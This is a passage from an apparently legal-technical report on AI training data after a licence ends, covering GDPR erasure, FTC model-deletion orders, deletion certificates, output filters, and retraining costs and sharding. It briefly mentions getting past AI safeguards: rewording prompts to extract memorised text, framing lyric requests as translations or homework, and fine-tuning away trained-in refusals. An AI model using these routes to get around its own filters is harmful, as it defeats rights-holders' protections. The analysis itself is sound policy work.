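- that someone could obtain it by querying the model, on purpose or by accident.

When a developer claims that a model is anonymous, regulators have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get personal data out of it. A model that only a company's employees can use may therefore need less testing than one the public can download. Output filters can reduce the risk that the model reveals personal data when queried, but not the risk that someone who has the weights extracts it directly. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. A developer that can't document its claim of anonymity may breach the GDPR's accountability rule for that reason alone.

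The anonymity test is much harder for developers to pass than the copyright tests for memorisation. The baker needs to find only her name and one fact about her in the model, whereas a novelist has to find a substantial piece of her text. The model can word the fact entirely differently from the article, and the EDPB also counts inaccurate information that a model has inferred statistically. It says a model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training can't be anonymous. Many general chatbots can answer questions about politicians and actors from training alone, so their developers would probably struggle to claim that the whole model is anonymous.

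But not everyone whose data was used in training can demand a new model. If the weights hold nothing about the baker, the developer has nothing of hers to erase from them, even if they hold a lot about a prime minister. If they hold her data, the duty to erase can extend to the weights. A later section covers whether unlearning can meet that duty. The EDPB suggests that developers let people report outputs that reveal their data, along with the prompts that produced them, so that the developer can reproduce the problem and try to fix it.

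### What follows from unlawful training

The EDPB also considered what happens to a model if the developer had no legal basis for training it. It described three situations.

In the first scenario, the model retains personal data and the same developer keeps using it. Regulators have to decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes the later use unlawful too. If the developer relies on legitimate interests for the later use, the unlawful training is a factor in the balancing test.

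In the second case, another company deploys the model. The EDPB expects that company to have checked where the training data came from and whether a regulator or court had found an infringement. A public ruling against the original developer could therefore create legal problems for every company using its weights in Europe, because none could easily claim not to have known about the ruling.

In the third scenario, the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then doesn't apply to running it, and the unlawful training doesn't affect the model's later use. Regulators can still penalise the training itself.

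Regulators can impose fines, temporarily limit processing, and order a developer to erase part of a dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, they can order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model, or both, but only if that is proportionate. They may consider the risk to people, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of personal data, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. They can also consider that the developer could fix the problem by retraining. A regulator would find it hard to justify destroying a general model over one baker's story, but could much more easily justify destroying a model fine-tuned on thousands of stolen medical records.

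These three situations all start with unlawful training. The opinion doesn't directly settle the more common case in this field, in which a developer trained lawfully and somebody later objects. That developer is better placed to resist an order to delete the model. But if the weights contain the objector's data, running the model uses that data, and the developer needs a legal basis for that use today as well as for the original training.

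### What European regulators have done with licensed news

The clearest regulatory action on a news licence came three weeks before the EDPB's opinion. In September 2024 OpenAI announced a deal with GEDI, one of Italy's largest publishers. On 27 November the Italian data protection authority formally warned both companies that they might be about to break the GDPR. According to Bouché and Steketee, the authority doubted that GEDI's interest in innovative journalism could justify transferring articles for model training. It also pointed out that the archive contained sensitive data and criminal records, and that a privacy policy on GEDI's website would reach readers but not the people in the stories. The companies suspended the deal and had not resumed it when Bouché and Steketee wrote.

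The authority didn't order anyone to delete a model. Its timing helped both sides, because a publisher can remove sensitive stories from an archive before training far more easily than a developer can deal with them afterwards. GEDI also left out its most obvious interest, money. Bouché and Steketee note that a commercial interest can qualify under European case law, so another publisher might make a better case by citing that interest.

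In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to confirm that developers can use legitimate interests as a basis for AI training, and to add an exception for sensitive data. The proposal kept the necessity and balancing tests. Bouché and Steketee therefore think it would make little difference to news licences, and they report that the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor read the proposal the same way in February 2026.

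### The FTC's model deletion orders

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the GDPR's right to erasure. Its consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has instead made several companies destroy models as a penalty for misusing people's data. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement. The Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* traces the practice to a 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that harvested Facebook users' data.

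| Case | Conduct the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Misled users of a photo app about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had left | Departed users' photos and videos, face data created without consent, and models built with users' biometric data | 30 days for photos and videos, 90 for the rest |
| WW and Kurbo, 2022 | Collected children's data without parental consent | The data, and models built with it | 30 days for data, 90 for models |
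| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used face recognition in shops without reasonable safeguards | Customers' images, and models and algorithms derived from them | 45 days for photos and videos |
| OkCupid, 2026 | Gave users' photos to an AI company against its own privacy policy | Nothing | None |

Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021), the company had told users it wouldn't apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned it on, but only users in some places had that choice. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to delete any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users, even if the photos had contributed very little to it. Users could save their face embeddings (the numbers describing their faces) from deletion by consenting within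 90 days, but the order had no similar exception for models. Everalbum had to swear that it had destroyed everything the order covered, except material that a court or another law required it to preserve.

WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that hundreds of users signed up as over 13, later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and kept their access. The order used the same "in whole or in part" wording for models, as the law firm Wiley's *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children’s Personal Information* (2022) points out. The companies also paid $1.5 million.

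Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, used face recognition to watch its customers. According to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*, the FTC said the company had failed to test the system's accuracy or check whether it would disproportionately harm people of particular races or genders. The case was more about how Rite Aid used the images than how it got them. The 45-day deadline in the table comes from HIPAA Journal. According to the FTC's announcement, Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete the images and any algorithms they had built from them.

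The FTC's latest case in this group had a much milder outcome. The FTC alleged that OkCupid, a dating site, had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a company OkCupid's founders had invested in, without any contractual limit on their use. The March 2026 settlement only bans OkCupid and its affiliate Match from misrepresenting their privacy practices. Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026) notes that the settlement lacks the compliance programme found in many earlier orders. Clarifai deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, although the FTC hadn't accused it of wrongdoing.

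### Why a valid licence is different

FTC commissioners justified the Everalbum order by comparing a model to profits made through deception. Rohit Chopra wrote that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception", according to World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*. Rebecca Slaughter compared the model to money that companies make from deceptive marketing, according to Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021). Weil adds that some earlier FTC orders had required companies to delete the data but let them keep their algorithms.

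That reasoning doesn't apply to the publisher in the opening case. The developer trained with permission, so the model wasn't the product of deception, and the end of the licence doesn't change that. The publisher may have a contract claim, but it can't sue under the FTC Act, which only the government can enforce. Everalbum, WW and Rite Aid settled, so their orders don't show what a judge would have decided.

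The orders are more relevant if the licence was defective from the start. Suppose a forum promises its users that it won't share their private messages, then licenses the messages to a developer. The developer has a signed contract, but the forum had no right to make the deal, and the FTC could accuse the forum of deceiving its users. The developer might escape blame, as Clarifai did, and still come under pressure to delete its model. If the developer knew about the broken promise, the FTC would have a stronger case against it too.

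A developer can also get into legal trouble by breaking its own promises about deletion. Part of the Everalbum case concerned people who had willingly uploaded photos and later left the app. The company had said it would delete their photos but kept them. If a developer tells people that closing an account removes their posts from its models, but deletes only the stored posts, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive even if the developer had permission to use every post when it trained the models.

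## Stopping use, deleting copies and filtering outputs

A developer can meet several of a licensor's usual requests within days, because they involve stored files and running software, not the model's weights. It can stop collecting the archive, remove it from retrieval, delete its copies and block answers that quote it. These steps don't remove what the model learned, but they may be all the contract requires, and they limit unlicensed copying while the two sides argue about the model.

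### The first few days

Suppose the publisher in the opening case writes that its licence has ended and the developer must "remove our content". The developer should record when the notice arrived, who sent it, which works it covers and why the permission ended. If the notice doesn't make clear whether the publisher wants the files deleted, the model withdrawn or future training stopped, the developer should ask. The reply also matters, because Alexi's letter refusing to change anything weakened its later complaint that the notice it received was vague.

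Before a developer deletes anything, its lawyers have to decide whether it must keep the files as evidence, because hurrying to obey a deletion demand can damage its defence. In the United States, a company that is being sued, or reasonably expects to be, has to preserve relevant material. A letter threatening a lawsuit is normally enough to require a litigation hold, which is an instruction to staff to preserve that material. If the company loses electronic evidence that it should have kept, a federal judge can order steps to repair the harm. If it destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the judge can tell the jury to assume the evidence was unfavourable to the company, or even decide the case against the company.

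A legal duty to preserve evidence can conflict with a promise to delete data. In May 2025 a magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output logs for the news publishers' lawsuit, including conversations that users had deleted. OpenAI objected that complying would break its privacy commitments to people who had nothing to do with the case.

A developer under a legal hold can lock the archive where it is, limit access to a few named people, and block every training and retrieval job from reading it. Moving the files to an evidence store would make another copy. The developer should also ask the publisher to agree in writing that keeping the files for the dispute doesn't breach the destruction clause.

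Engineers stop ingestion by switching off the data feed, the crawlers and any scheduled imports, and telling contractors to do the same. A training run still reading the archive needs attention the same day because each pass makes more copies. The developer can save a checkpoint and pause the run, or continue it without the archive.

Removing the archive from retrieval means deleting its passages from the search index, along with their embeddings and any saved answers that quote them. Engineers can test the removal by asking questions that can be answered only from the archive. The product may get worse immediately. Sidley advises companies to agree on continuity terms in advance, including help moving to another source.

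Finally, the developer should list every model trained on the archive, including checkpoints, fine-tuned versions and models distilled from them, and record who holds each one. The list doesn't change any model, but it is needed to estimate the cost of retraining, and it is much easier to compile while the files still exist.

### Finding every copy

The best starting point is a dataset manifest, which records the files in each version of a dataset and where they came from. If the manifest gives every article an identifier that stays attached to it through cleaning and tokenisation, the developer can find the archive mostly by looking it up.

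The developer can search for copies of a withdrawn file by its hash, a short code that software calculates from the file's contents. Identical files always have the same hash, but changing a single comma produces a completely different one, so this method misses a copy of an article if someone has removed the headline.

Near-duplicate search can find altered copies. A common method splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, and measures the similarity of two documents as

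J = runs found in both ÷ runs found in either

Comparing every pair among billions of documents would take too long, so developers often use a shortcut called MinHash. Software reduces each document to a list of numbers, chosen so that two lists agree in about a fraction J of their positions. It then divides the lists into b bands of r numbers each, and compares two documents fully only if at least one band matches exactly. The chance of that is

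1 − (1 − Jʳ)ᵇ

With 20 bands of five numbers, the search finds 99.96% of pairs with a similarity of 0.8, but only 47% of pairs at 0.5 and about 5% at 0.3. The developer can choose settings that find more of these pairs, but they also produce more false matches to check.

### Copies from other routes

The developer may also have obtained the publisher's text from somebody else. For example, a blogger might quote 150 words of a 1,000-word article in an 850-word post. The two texts share 146 of their 1,696 distinct five-word runs, a similarity of about 0.09, so the search above has roughly one chance in ten thousand of finding the post. A search for long identical passages would find the quotation. But the publisher's licence never covered the blog, so the end of that licence doesn't obviously require the developer to delete the post, though the publisher might have a separate copyright claim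 over the quoted words.

Syndicated copies are easy to find, but it is hard to tell whether the developer may keep them. A regional newspaper may have bought a withdrawn article, given it a new headline and later licensed its own archive to the same developer. Whether that copy can stay depends on whether the regional paper had the right to license it for AI training. Neither the engineers who find the copy nor the developer's lawyers can determine this without seeing the contract under which the paper bought the article, and the developer isn't a party to that contract.

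Web crawls are probably the largest source of stray copies. The music publishers suing Anthropic say it got their lyrics from its own crawling and from outside datasets including Common Crawl and the Pile, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG, Concord, and ABKCO file new motion* (2026). Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content* reports that The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers have accused Brave Software of selling scraped news to AI developers. A developer could delete the whole licensed folder and still train its next model on most of the same articles.

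### Common Crawl and The Stack

Common Crawl is a nonprofit that copies billions of web pages and publishes them for free. A filtered version of its collection made up 60% of GPT-3's training mix, according to OpenAI's paper on the model. Common Crawl is still adding to the collection, and its October 2026 archive holds 2.16 billion pages.

In June 2026 Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping its members' protected content and delete what it already held. The group's members include the Associated Press, The New York Times and Bloomberg (Search Engine Land, *Publishers push Common Crawl to stop collecting content for AI training*). Its lawyer wrote that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so publishers shouldn't have to ask to be left out (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*).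 Many publishers already block AI crawlers. But blocking Common Crawl's crawler has no effect on pages already in the archive, which anyone can still download (Search Engine Journal, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*).

Common Crawl explained in *Setting the Record Straight* (2025) that it cannot edit its archive files after publication "without breaking their integrity". Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. This makes an article harder to find, but a developer that downloads whole archive files to build a training dataset still gets it.

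The explanation is only partly convincing. To remove one page, Common Crawl would have to rewrite the file containing it and update the index that records each page's position. Doing this across petabytes of data would be slow and expensive, but possible.

Publishers also complain about what Common Crawl told them. In December 2024 its lawyer wrote to a group representing Danish publishers that about 50% of their content had been removed, and other publishers heard figures of up to 80%. The marketing news site PPC Land, summarising an Atlantic investigation, reports that many of these articles were still in the archive in 2025 and that no content file appeared to have changed since 2016. On the day The Atlantic published, a Dutch foundation announced that Common Crawl had removed two million news articles, according to Piracy Monitor's *Netherlands*. These accounts are hard to reconcile unless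 "removed" sometimes meant hidden from the index. Common Crawl denies misleading anyone and says it never described removal as instant or complete. Digital Content Next's lawyers are considering whether Common Crawl's statements amounted to fraudulent or negligent misrepresentation.

The Stack, a dataset of openly licensed computer code, has a better process. Its makers, the BigCode project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, let programmers check whether the dataset includes their code and ask to have it removed. The maintainers then leave that code out of the next version. People who download The Stack must agree to update their copy to the latest usable version, so a removal request, unlike Common Crawl's filtering, creates a duty for developers who already have the data.

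The process still has gaps. The maintainers can't easily check whether users have updated to the latest version, and a programmer who opts out may also have code in other people's repositories. Removals don't change models already trained on an earlier version. A developer that uses any open dataset should record which version it trained on and check regularly for removals, because it may not receive notice of them.

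### Deleting the files and proving it

Once no hold applies, the developer can delete the files from its own storage and have contractors delete theirs. Backups often can't be edited one file at a time, so developers usually let them expire on a fixed schedule. In the meantime, someone may restore an old backup, or a crawler may collect the articles again. To catch both, the developer can keep a suppression list of the deleted articles' identifiers and hashes, and check restored and new data against it.

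A licensor can't see inside the developer's systems, so it will want written proof. "We have deleted your content" is too vague to be much use to either side. A good certificate would state:

- the works and dataset versions covered, with file counts and hashes;
- the places searched, including backups and contractors' systems;
- the search methods and similarity thresholds used;
- when and how each copy was deleted, and who was responsible;
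- everything kept, with the reason and an expected deletion date;
- the models trained on the archive, and whether their weights have changed.

The last two items protect the developer as well as the licensor. If the developer keeps a copy under a litigation hold, or a syndicated copy under another licence, a certificate of complete deletion is false. If the certificate doesn't mention the weights, it may mislead a publisher that assumes the model retains nothing from its books. The developer should also avoid stating what percentage of the content is gone unless it has measured this and can identify what was removed.

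The licensor may be entitled to an audit as well as a certificate. Sidley notes that audit rights, like deletion duties, may still apply after a training licence ends. Auditors could search the developer's datasets for a sample of articles, which would provide far more information than a signed certificate. The developer may reasonably want an independent auditor, since the same datasets will contain its other suppliers' material.

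### Reddit and deletion that never finishes

A licence for a live feed can require developers to delete data daily, starting long before the contract ends. When Reddit users delete their posts or comments, Reddit requires AI companies that license its data to delete their copies too. Its Compliance API notifies licensees when someone deletes a post. Google and OpenAI have licences that prohibit the use of deleted posts, according to eWeek's *Reddit Sues Anthropic for Scraping Forums Without Permission*.

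Anthropic has no such licence. Reddit sued it in a California state court in June 2025, alleging that it had scraped posts to train Claude and had refused to remove deleted posts. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Sues Anthropic For Allegedly Scraping Data To Train Chatbot*, Anthropic said in July 2024 that it had put Reddit on a block list, but Reddit alleges that its logs show Anthropic's bots visiting more than 100,000 times in the following months. Reddit wants damages, Anthropic's profits and an order against further use of its data. PPC Land reports that it also wants technology derived from the posts taken off the market, which could include Claude.

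Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025) reports that Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's contract claims and most of its others are really copyright claims, which state law can't duplicate. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Insists Anthropic AI-Scraping Suit Isn't A Copyright Case* (2025) reports Reddit's reply that each of its claims requires something a copyright claim doesn't. The dispute matters for deletion because Reddit generally doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts. If Anthropic is right, a website would struggle to enforce a deletion rule against a company that never signed a licence, and users would have to rely on their own copyright or on privacy law.

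Reddit also argues, according to The Decoder, that without a licence and the Compliance API, nobody can confirm whether deleted posts remain in Claude. That is true, but the API doesn't completely solve the problem for licensees either. Suppose a licensed developer trains a model on a post in March, and the post's author deletes it in April. The developer receives the notification, removes the post from its dataset and leaves it out of the next training run, but the March model has still learned from it. A ban on "using" deleted posts might or might not cover continuing to run that model, so a developer signing such a licence should ask whether it does.

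To act on each notification, the developer also needs to store Reddit's identifier with every copy of a post, including copies in cleaned and tokenised datasets. If it drops the identifiers during cleaning, it will receive thousands of valid deletion notices that it can't match to its copies.

### How output filters work

An output filter blocks or alters a model's answers without changing its weights. A matching filter compares each answer with an index of protected works. An exact filter looks for identical runs of words, while a fuzzy filter allows some differences.

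Here is a passage from an invented novel, with 56 words:

> The ferry left without Marta on the morning the harbour froze. She stood at the rail of the empty pier, counting the lamps along the far shore, and told herself that a man who wanted to be found would have lit one. She had stopped counting by noon, when the ice had reached the lighthouse steps.

Suppose the filter blocks any answer with 50 consecutive words from the novel. If the model produces this passage, the filter reacts at the 50th word, "lighthouse". Most chatbots display their answers as they write them, so the user may already have read the first 49 words unless the developer delays the display. Now suppose the model writes this instead:

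The ferry sailed without her on the morning the harbour froze. Marta stood at the rail of the deserted pier, counting the lamps along the far shore, and told herself that a man who hoped to be found would have lit one. By midday the ice had reached the lighthouse steps, and she had given up counting.

This version keeps 51 of the original 56 words in the same order, but its longest unbroken match is 15 words, so the filter lets it through. The novelist would have a strong argument that it copies her work. A fuzzy filter that tolerates one changed word in five would catch it.

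Lowering the threshold catches more copying but also blocks more lawful answers. A ten-word limit would block many short quotations in book reviews, as well as standard legal notices that appear in thousands of documents. The right setting depends on the type of work. A fifty-word limit is much too high for song lyrics, since a whole chorus may be shorter. An English index won't catch a French translation at any setting.

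Classifiers are models trained to recognise a type of request or answer, such as a request for the full lyrics of a song, without having to find matching text. They can catch a paraphrase or translation that a matching filter misses, but they can also wrongly flag a student's question about a song as an attempt to copy it. Developers can also instruct or train the main model to refuse such requests.

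A matching filter needs something to match against. If a licence requires the developer to destroy every copy of an archive, keeping a searchable copy inside the filter breaches it. The developer could instead keep only a hash of each 50-word run. A 100,000-word novel has 99,951 of these runs, and nobody can read the book from their hashes. But hashes work only for exact matching, and a clause that covers "anything derived from" the archive may cover them too. The suppression list raises the same problem. The simplest solution is for the licensor to give written permission to keep a copy only for blocking, which it has good reason to do if it wants the filter to work.

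### The guardrails in Concord v. Anthropic

Universal, Concord and ABKCO sued Anthropic in October 2023, alleging that it had trained Claude on their song lyrics without permission and that Claude reproduced the lyrics for users. The companies say Anthropic added filters, which both sides call guardrails, only after they sued.

On 2 January 2025 Judge Eumi Lee approved Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025). Anthropic agreed to keep its guardrails on existing models and to apply similar ones to the inputs and outputs of future models. It may change the guardrails, but not in ways that "materially diminish" how well they work. If the publishers report that lyrics are getting through, Anthropic must investigate and reply in writing, saying when and how it will fix the problem or that it won't. The publishers can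 also go back to the judge quickly.

The agreement doesn't specify how often the guardrails may fail or record how well they worked when the parties signed, so it is hard to prove that a later version is materially worse. The reporting procedure is probably more useful to the publishers, because it forces Anthropic to take a position on each failure they find.

Universal said that the order was "effectively acknowledging the merits" of the publishers' claims about outputs, according to Music Business Worldwide. That is hard to reconcile with the agreement, which provides that nothing in it is an admission of liability. Anthropic gained a narrower dispute. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) explains that when Lee considered the publishers' request for a preliminary injunction in March 2025, she had only the training issue left to decide. She refused the injunction,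 finding that money could compensate for any harm.

The guardrails later helped the publishers with another claim, that Anthropic contributed to infringement by Claude's users. To prove it, the publishers must show that Anthropic knew about specific infringements. According to Loeb & Loeb, Lee let the claim proceed in October 2025 because the guardrails analysed prompts and answers, and so could plausibly have alerted Anthropic each time someone got the lyrics. She decided only that the claim was plausible. Even so, a developer that installs a filter should expect the other side to ask for its logs, and should have someone act on what they contain. Going without a filter would hardly be safer, given the Munich ruling against OpenAI.

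In March 2026 the publishers asked Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed. In Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), they say that Claude gave them exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs in the case when they asked directly. They also say the guardrails "have not prevented all outputs", and give examples from after the lawsuit began, including "American Girl" and "White Christmas". They say users have received lyrics after asking for translations, guitar chords, homework help or a new song. A classifier that looks only for direct requests for lyrics would miss most of these requests.

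Neither side appears to have published the figures needed to calculate a failure rate for the guardrails, which are the number of attempts made with them running and the share that succeeded. The figure of 499 is only the number of songs whose lyrics appeared in the publishers' tests. Research on filters in general is not encouraging for licensors. In 2022 Daphne Ippolito and colleagues built a filter that blocked every exact match with a model's training data, and found that small changes to the style of a prompt still brought out memorised text in slightly altered form. Rewording also got researchers past Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards in the Harry Potter test.

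An imperfect filter can still affect a lawsuit. The same publishers sued Anthropic again in January 2026, over more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic asked the judge to dismiss the claim about outputs, but not the claim that it had copied the lyrics for training. It argued that the complaint "lacks even a single example" of an infringing answer, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reports that a judge dismissed claims against the company and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in November 2026, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint.

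Lee heard arguments in the first case on 21 October 2026 without ruling, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). The publishers' lawyer also objected to synthetic lyrics, telling her that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for them in six months and arguing that they could crowd the market, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). A matching filter can't address that objection, because a new song may share no long run of words with any existing one. At another October hearing, Lee complained that she couldn't get clear answers about which categories of output were at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

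### Models that people have downloaded

Filtering depends on the developer controlling the service. A matching filter is separate software that runs alongside the model, so anyone who downloads released weights can run the model without it. A refusal trained into the weights remains in the downloaded copy, but users can often remove it with a little fine-tuning.

A developer that has released its weights can still filter its own chatbot, ask hosting companies to do the same, and require filters in the licence for the weights. These measures will reduce the number of people who see the withdrawn text, because many people use a hosted service rather than downloading a model. The measures don't affect copies that people already run on their own computers, and the developer usually can't find out who has those copies.

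Filtering outputs also does little to answer a claim that the weights contain a copy of the work, which each download may distribute. The developer can stop offering that version of the model for download, but to release another, it will have to change the weights or train new ones.

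## Retraining without the withdrawn data

A developer that has to change its model's weights can remove the archive from the dataset and train a new model from random weights. The archive has no influence on the new model, so computer scientists use retraining as the standard for judging every cheaper method. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) calls the goal retrain equivalence. A model meets it if its predictions on test questions are almost the same as those of a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Full retraining meets it trivially, but costs millions of dollars even for a medium-sized model.

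### What a retrained model proves

A publisher can't confirm the removal by comparing the old and new weights. Training begins with random numbers and usually shuffles the data, so two runs on identical data produce different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, therefore call a removal successful only if each model the training process could produce is exactly as likely as it would have been if the developer had never had the data. They say that retraining from scratch gives the data's owner a certificate of removal, but they assume that the developer is honest. A publisher in a dispute will want to see the dataset manifest and the training logs, and may want an auditor to check them.

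Asking the new model questions about the withdrawn data doesn't show whether that data was left out of retraining. Yoon and colleagues point out that a properly retrained model may still give partly correct answers about the removed data. If a publisher withdraws its articles about a flood that three other newspapers covered, a model trained on those newspapers can still answer questions about it.

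Retraining fails if the archive gets back into the training data by another route. Stray copies in web crawls are the obvious route, and the searches described earlier will find many of them. Synthetic data is easier to overlook. Developers often use an existing model to write practice questions, summaries or worked solutions for training the next one. If the existing model was trained on the archive, this material can pass on what it learned, sometimes including memorised passages. Distillation has the same effect on a larger scale. To prevent this, a developer has to leave out the earlier model's output too, which it can do only if it recorded which model wrote each synthetic document.

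### What retraining costs

A common rule of thumb for the computation needed to train a language model is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter (weight) to make a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and about four more to calculate the gradient. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations.

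If the developer rents Nvidia H100 chips and gets 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each, about 40% of the chip's maximum, the run takes 4.4 million chip-hours, or 18 days on 10,000 chips. The assumed speed may be optimistic. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens, using 512 H100s for three days. By the same formula, each chip managed about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and at that speed the example run would take 5.5 million chip-hours. Meta reported 7 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 70B, which has about the same number of parameters and training tokens as the example.

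Rental prices vary too. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the price of actual deals in mid-October 2026 at $2.74 an hour, against a median advertised price of $3.53. By 28 November the implied price was $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Chip-hours needed | At $2.74 | At $2.95 | At $3.53 |
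|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 million (the assumed speed) | $12.0 million | $12.9 million | $15.4 million |
| 5.5 million (the FlexOlmo speed) | $15.2 million | $16.3 million | $19.5 million |
| 7.0 million (Meta's reported total) | $19.2 million | $20.7 million | $24.7 million |

Newer chips are faster but won't necessarily make retraining cheaper. The November article lists Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour, so it would have to train more than three times as fast as an H100 to lower the total cost.

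The largest models cost far more. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as many tokens, needs a hundred times the computation, or about $1.3 billion at $2.95 an hour. (Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, and the formula should then count only those.)

These figures exclude post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse dangerous requests. The developer has to repeat this work because it was done on the old weights. It also has to test the new model for quality and safety, and customers may have to adjust software they built around the old one. If all this added a quarter to the $12.9 million, the total would be about $16 million.

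The delay from retraining can cost a developer more than the computing. A developer whose model earns $10 million a month loses $30 million in revenue if it has to take the model offline for three months. When negotiating with a publisher, the developer should therefore try hard to keep the old model running until the new one is ready.

At the $5,000 a book that HarperCollins's licensee paid, $12.9 million would license about 2,600 books. Retraining a model because one novelist has withdrawn therefore costs far more than her licence did. It looks less unreasonable when a publisher withdraws thousands of titles, or when the developer can handle many withdrawals in one run.

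### Restarting from a checkpoint

The developer doesn't have to go back to random numbers if it saved a checkpoint before the archive first entered training. It can resume from there without the archive, and the cost falls to

cost of full retraining × (1 − share of training already done at the checkpoint)

Suppose a developer trained a model on 13.5 trillion tokens of web pages, then added licensed books for the last 1.5 trillion tokens. Restarting from a checkpoint saved before the books were added would cost a tenth of the full run, or about $1.3 million at $2.95 an hour, plus post-training. If the books were added halfway through, it would cost about $6.5 million. If they were included from the first day, the developer would have to repeat the full run, because every checkpoint would have been trained on them. Apple added licensed data at later stages, so it would have less training to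 repeat.

To resume training properly, the developer needs both the weights and the training software's running averages of past gradients. Without those averages, the restarted run may behave differently. A complete checkpoint for a 70-billion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte, which is cheap to store compared with retraining. The developer also needs logs that show when the licensed books first appeared in the training data, because a checkpoint from before the licensed copies were added doesn't help much if the same books were already in the web crawl.

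If the developer used the archive only for fine-tuning, it can return to the base model and repeat the fine-tuning without the archive. It also needs to replace any models it later distilled or fine-tuned from the affected one.

One drawback of adding licensed data last is that its influence may be slower to remove with the approximate methods covered in the next section. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same four datasets in different orders, then tried to remove one dataset's influence with such methods. Removal was usually slowest when the model had learned that dataset last. A developer that plans to add licensed data late should therefore keep the checkpoint from before that data is added, because approximate methods may work badly.

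### Splitting the data into shards

In a 2021 conference paper, Bourtoule and colleagues described SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a training method designed to let a developer remove data by retraining only part of a system. The developer divides the data into separate groups, called shards, and trains a model on each in isolation. To answer a question, the system runs every model and combines their answers, usually by majority vote.

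With 20 equal shards, a developer that kept a publisher's whole archive in one shard has to retrain one model on a twentieth of the data, which costs about 5% of the original training. The saving shrinks quickly if the withdrawn items are scattered. When K items are spread at random over S shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ)

If training data is split at random into 20 shards, 20 withdrawn items will fall in about 13 of them, and 60 items in about 19. A publisher's 10,000 articles would almost certainly fall in every shard, so the developer would have to retrain everything.

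Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to withdraw. They had personal data in mind, and a company can only guess which users will ask for deletion. Licences are easier to plan for because many have an end date. A developer could put all the data whose licences expire in 2028 into one shard and retrain that shard's model once.

Within each shard, SISA also adds data in slices and saves a checkpoint before each one. For a single item at a random position, slicing makes retraining at most 1.5 times faster on average. The speedup is small because each stage of training uses the new slice plus all the earlier ones, so the last stages take longest, and the developer usually has to repeat those.

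The experiments used classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight removals from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 removals from a set of house-number photographs 2.45 times faster. In both cases it lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a much harder test with 1,000 categories of picture, it was only 1.36 times faster for 39 removals. Top-five accuracy, the share of pictures for which the right label is among the model's top five guesses, fell by 19 points because each model was trained on too few examples of each category. Starting every shard from a model already trained on public data greatly reduced the loss in a similar test, but removal then works only if the withdrawn material was never in the public data.

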